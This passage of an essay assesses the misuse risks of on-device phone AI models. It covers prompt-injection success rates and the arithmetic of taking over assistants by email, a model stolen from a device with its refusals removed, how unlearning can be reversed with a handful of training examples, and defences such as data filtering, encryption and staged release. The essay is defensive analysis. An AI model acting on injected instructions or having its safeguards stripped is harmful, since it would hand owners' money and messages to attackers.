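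Strangers who send the assistant hostile text are the greater worry. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers with ten attempts at prompt injection still succeeded about half the time against major models released up to July 2025. If the attempts were independent, each had about a 7% chance of success (1 − 0.5^0.1 ≈ 0.067). At that rate, an attacker who sent one email to each of 10,000 people would take control of about 670 assistants, if every assistant processed the email.

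RSAC's attack showed that an attacker can also take control of a phone's model. That control would be much more harmful if the model were an assistant that could transfer money or forward private messages. Neither the availability of free open models nor stronger refusals would reduce this risk much.

The important change would be an assistant that can send messages, make payments or delete data without the owner's confirmation. A phone maker can require confirmation for those actions no matter how capable the model becomes.

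### Weights copied off the device

If someone copied Apple's weights off a device and posted them online, it would have the same effect as Apple releasing an open model. Anyone could then modify the model to remove its refusals and run it without Apple's filters, and a software update wouldn't affect the copies.

Only one person has to succeed in copying the model. A licence that forbids reverse engineering restrains a researcher such as Simon but not a criminal. Besides obtaining the file, however, the copier would have to get past any encryption and write software that selects and loads the experts as the model requires.

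For now, a leak would probably add little harm. Apple already gave developers a copy of its 2025 model for training adapters, and the base model of Gemini Nano 4 is open. Anyone who could get a leaked copy of AFM 3 Core Advanced could instead use open models that may well be better.

A leak would become serious if the built-in model had become more capable than those open models. In the table above, a 5% success rate raises expected successes from 27.2 to 50 only if all 1,000 people have a compatible phone. A leak would extend that help to people with other hardware, and Apple could never withdraw the leaked model. A working copy on a non-Apple computer would be clear evidence of a leak.

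### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

A phone maker can prepare for a leak and for better jailbreaks by filtering the most dangerous material out of the model's training data. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate a capability that the model doesn't have. In the studies they cite, models trained on filtered data resisted harmful retraining far better than models whose developers tried to fix them afterwards. The filtering didn't make the models worse at unrelated tasks.

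The best-known of these studies is *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* significantly reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons. Filtering in several stages used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Casper and O'Brien both worked on the original study, so their assessment isn't independent.

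Filtering training data doesn't always work. The main example is OpenAI's gpt-oss, for which Wallace and colleagues found filtering ineffective, according to Casper and colleagues. It is hard to tell why, because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used for filtering.

Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering but not for narrow scientific topics or simple tendencies such as writing abusive text. It is also unclear whether developers can remove knowledge of hacking without losing the closely related knowledge that defenders need. For a phone assistant, filtering therefore protects against the rarest and most severe misuse but not against harassment and simple scams.

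Even so, filtering suits phone makers better than most developers. An assistant that summarises notifications has little need for advanced virology. Missing knowledge also causes less trouble than refusals. The health app that stopped working on iOS 27 needed a model that would accept words like "progesterone", and a precise enough filter for weapons research would keep that vocabulary.

A model trained on filtered text can still use dangerous information that it finds through a web search or that a user pastes into the prompt. If the model also learns by imitating a larger one, it could pick up what the larger one knows, so Apple would have to filter Gemini's answers too.

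### Tamper resistance and encryption

Developers have also tried to remove dangerous knowledge after training, a technique called unlearning, and to make a model's safeguards hard to undo. The results so far are poor. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers can reverse unlearning by training the model on fewer than 100 examples. Tse and colleagues cite a study that needed only ten, all unrelated to the dangerous subject, which suggests unlearning had hidden the knowledge without erasing it. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make undoing them harder.

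Tamper resistance helps only once an attacker has the weights, so a phone maker would gain less from it than from better filters, at least until the weights leak. Developers of open-weight models need it much more because they publish their weights.

A newer approach trains certain capabilities into separate parts of the model so that the developer can leave those parts out of the public version. It could suit a design like Apple's, which already divides the model into experts, but Apple hasn't said whether its experts correspond to subjects. Researchers have shown the approach only at small scale.

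Encryption could make a leak of the weights less likely, though it would not stop a jailbreak. Tse and colleagues describe schemes in which a model runs only after an authorised decryption step, with the graphics chip managing the keys. Nobody has demonstrated these on a frontier-sized model. Scale is less of an obstacle on a phone, where the model takes up a few gigabytes and the company often designs the chip as well. The harder problem is that the phone has to decrypt the weights to use them, and the attacker may own the phone.

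### Testing each model before it ships

Simon found that Apple runs two small safety models, each with about 300 million parameters, separately from the main model. Apple could therefore improve them without replacing the main model.

Before each upgrade, the company can also remove the new model's refusals and compare the result with uncensored open models that fit the same phone. A second comparison, between people using the model and people with only web search, would show how much it helps those who would never install another model. If the new model does much better on a dangerous task, the company can release it first to a small group of users, much as Z.ai did with its security partners. Unlike Z.ai, it could still withdraw the model afterwards, as long as nobody had copied the weights.
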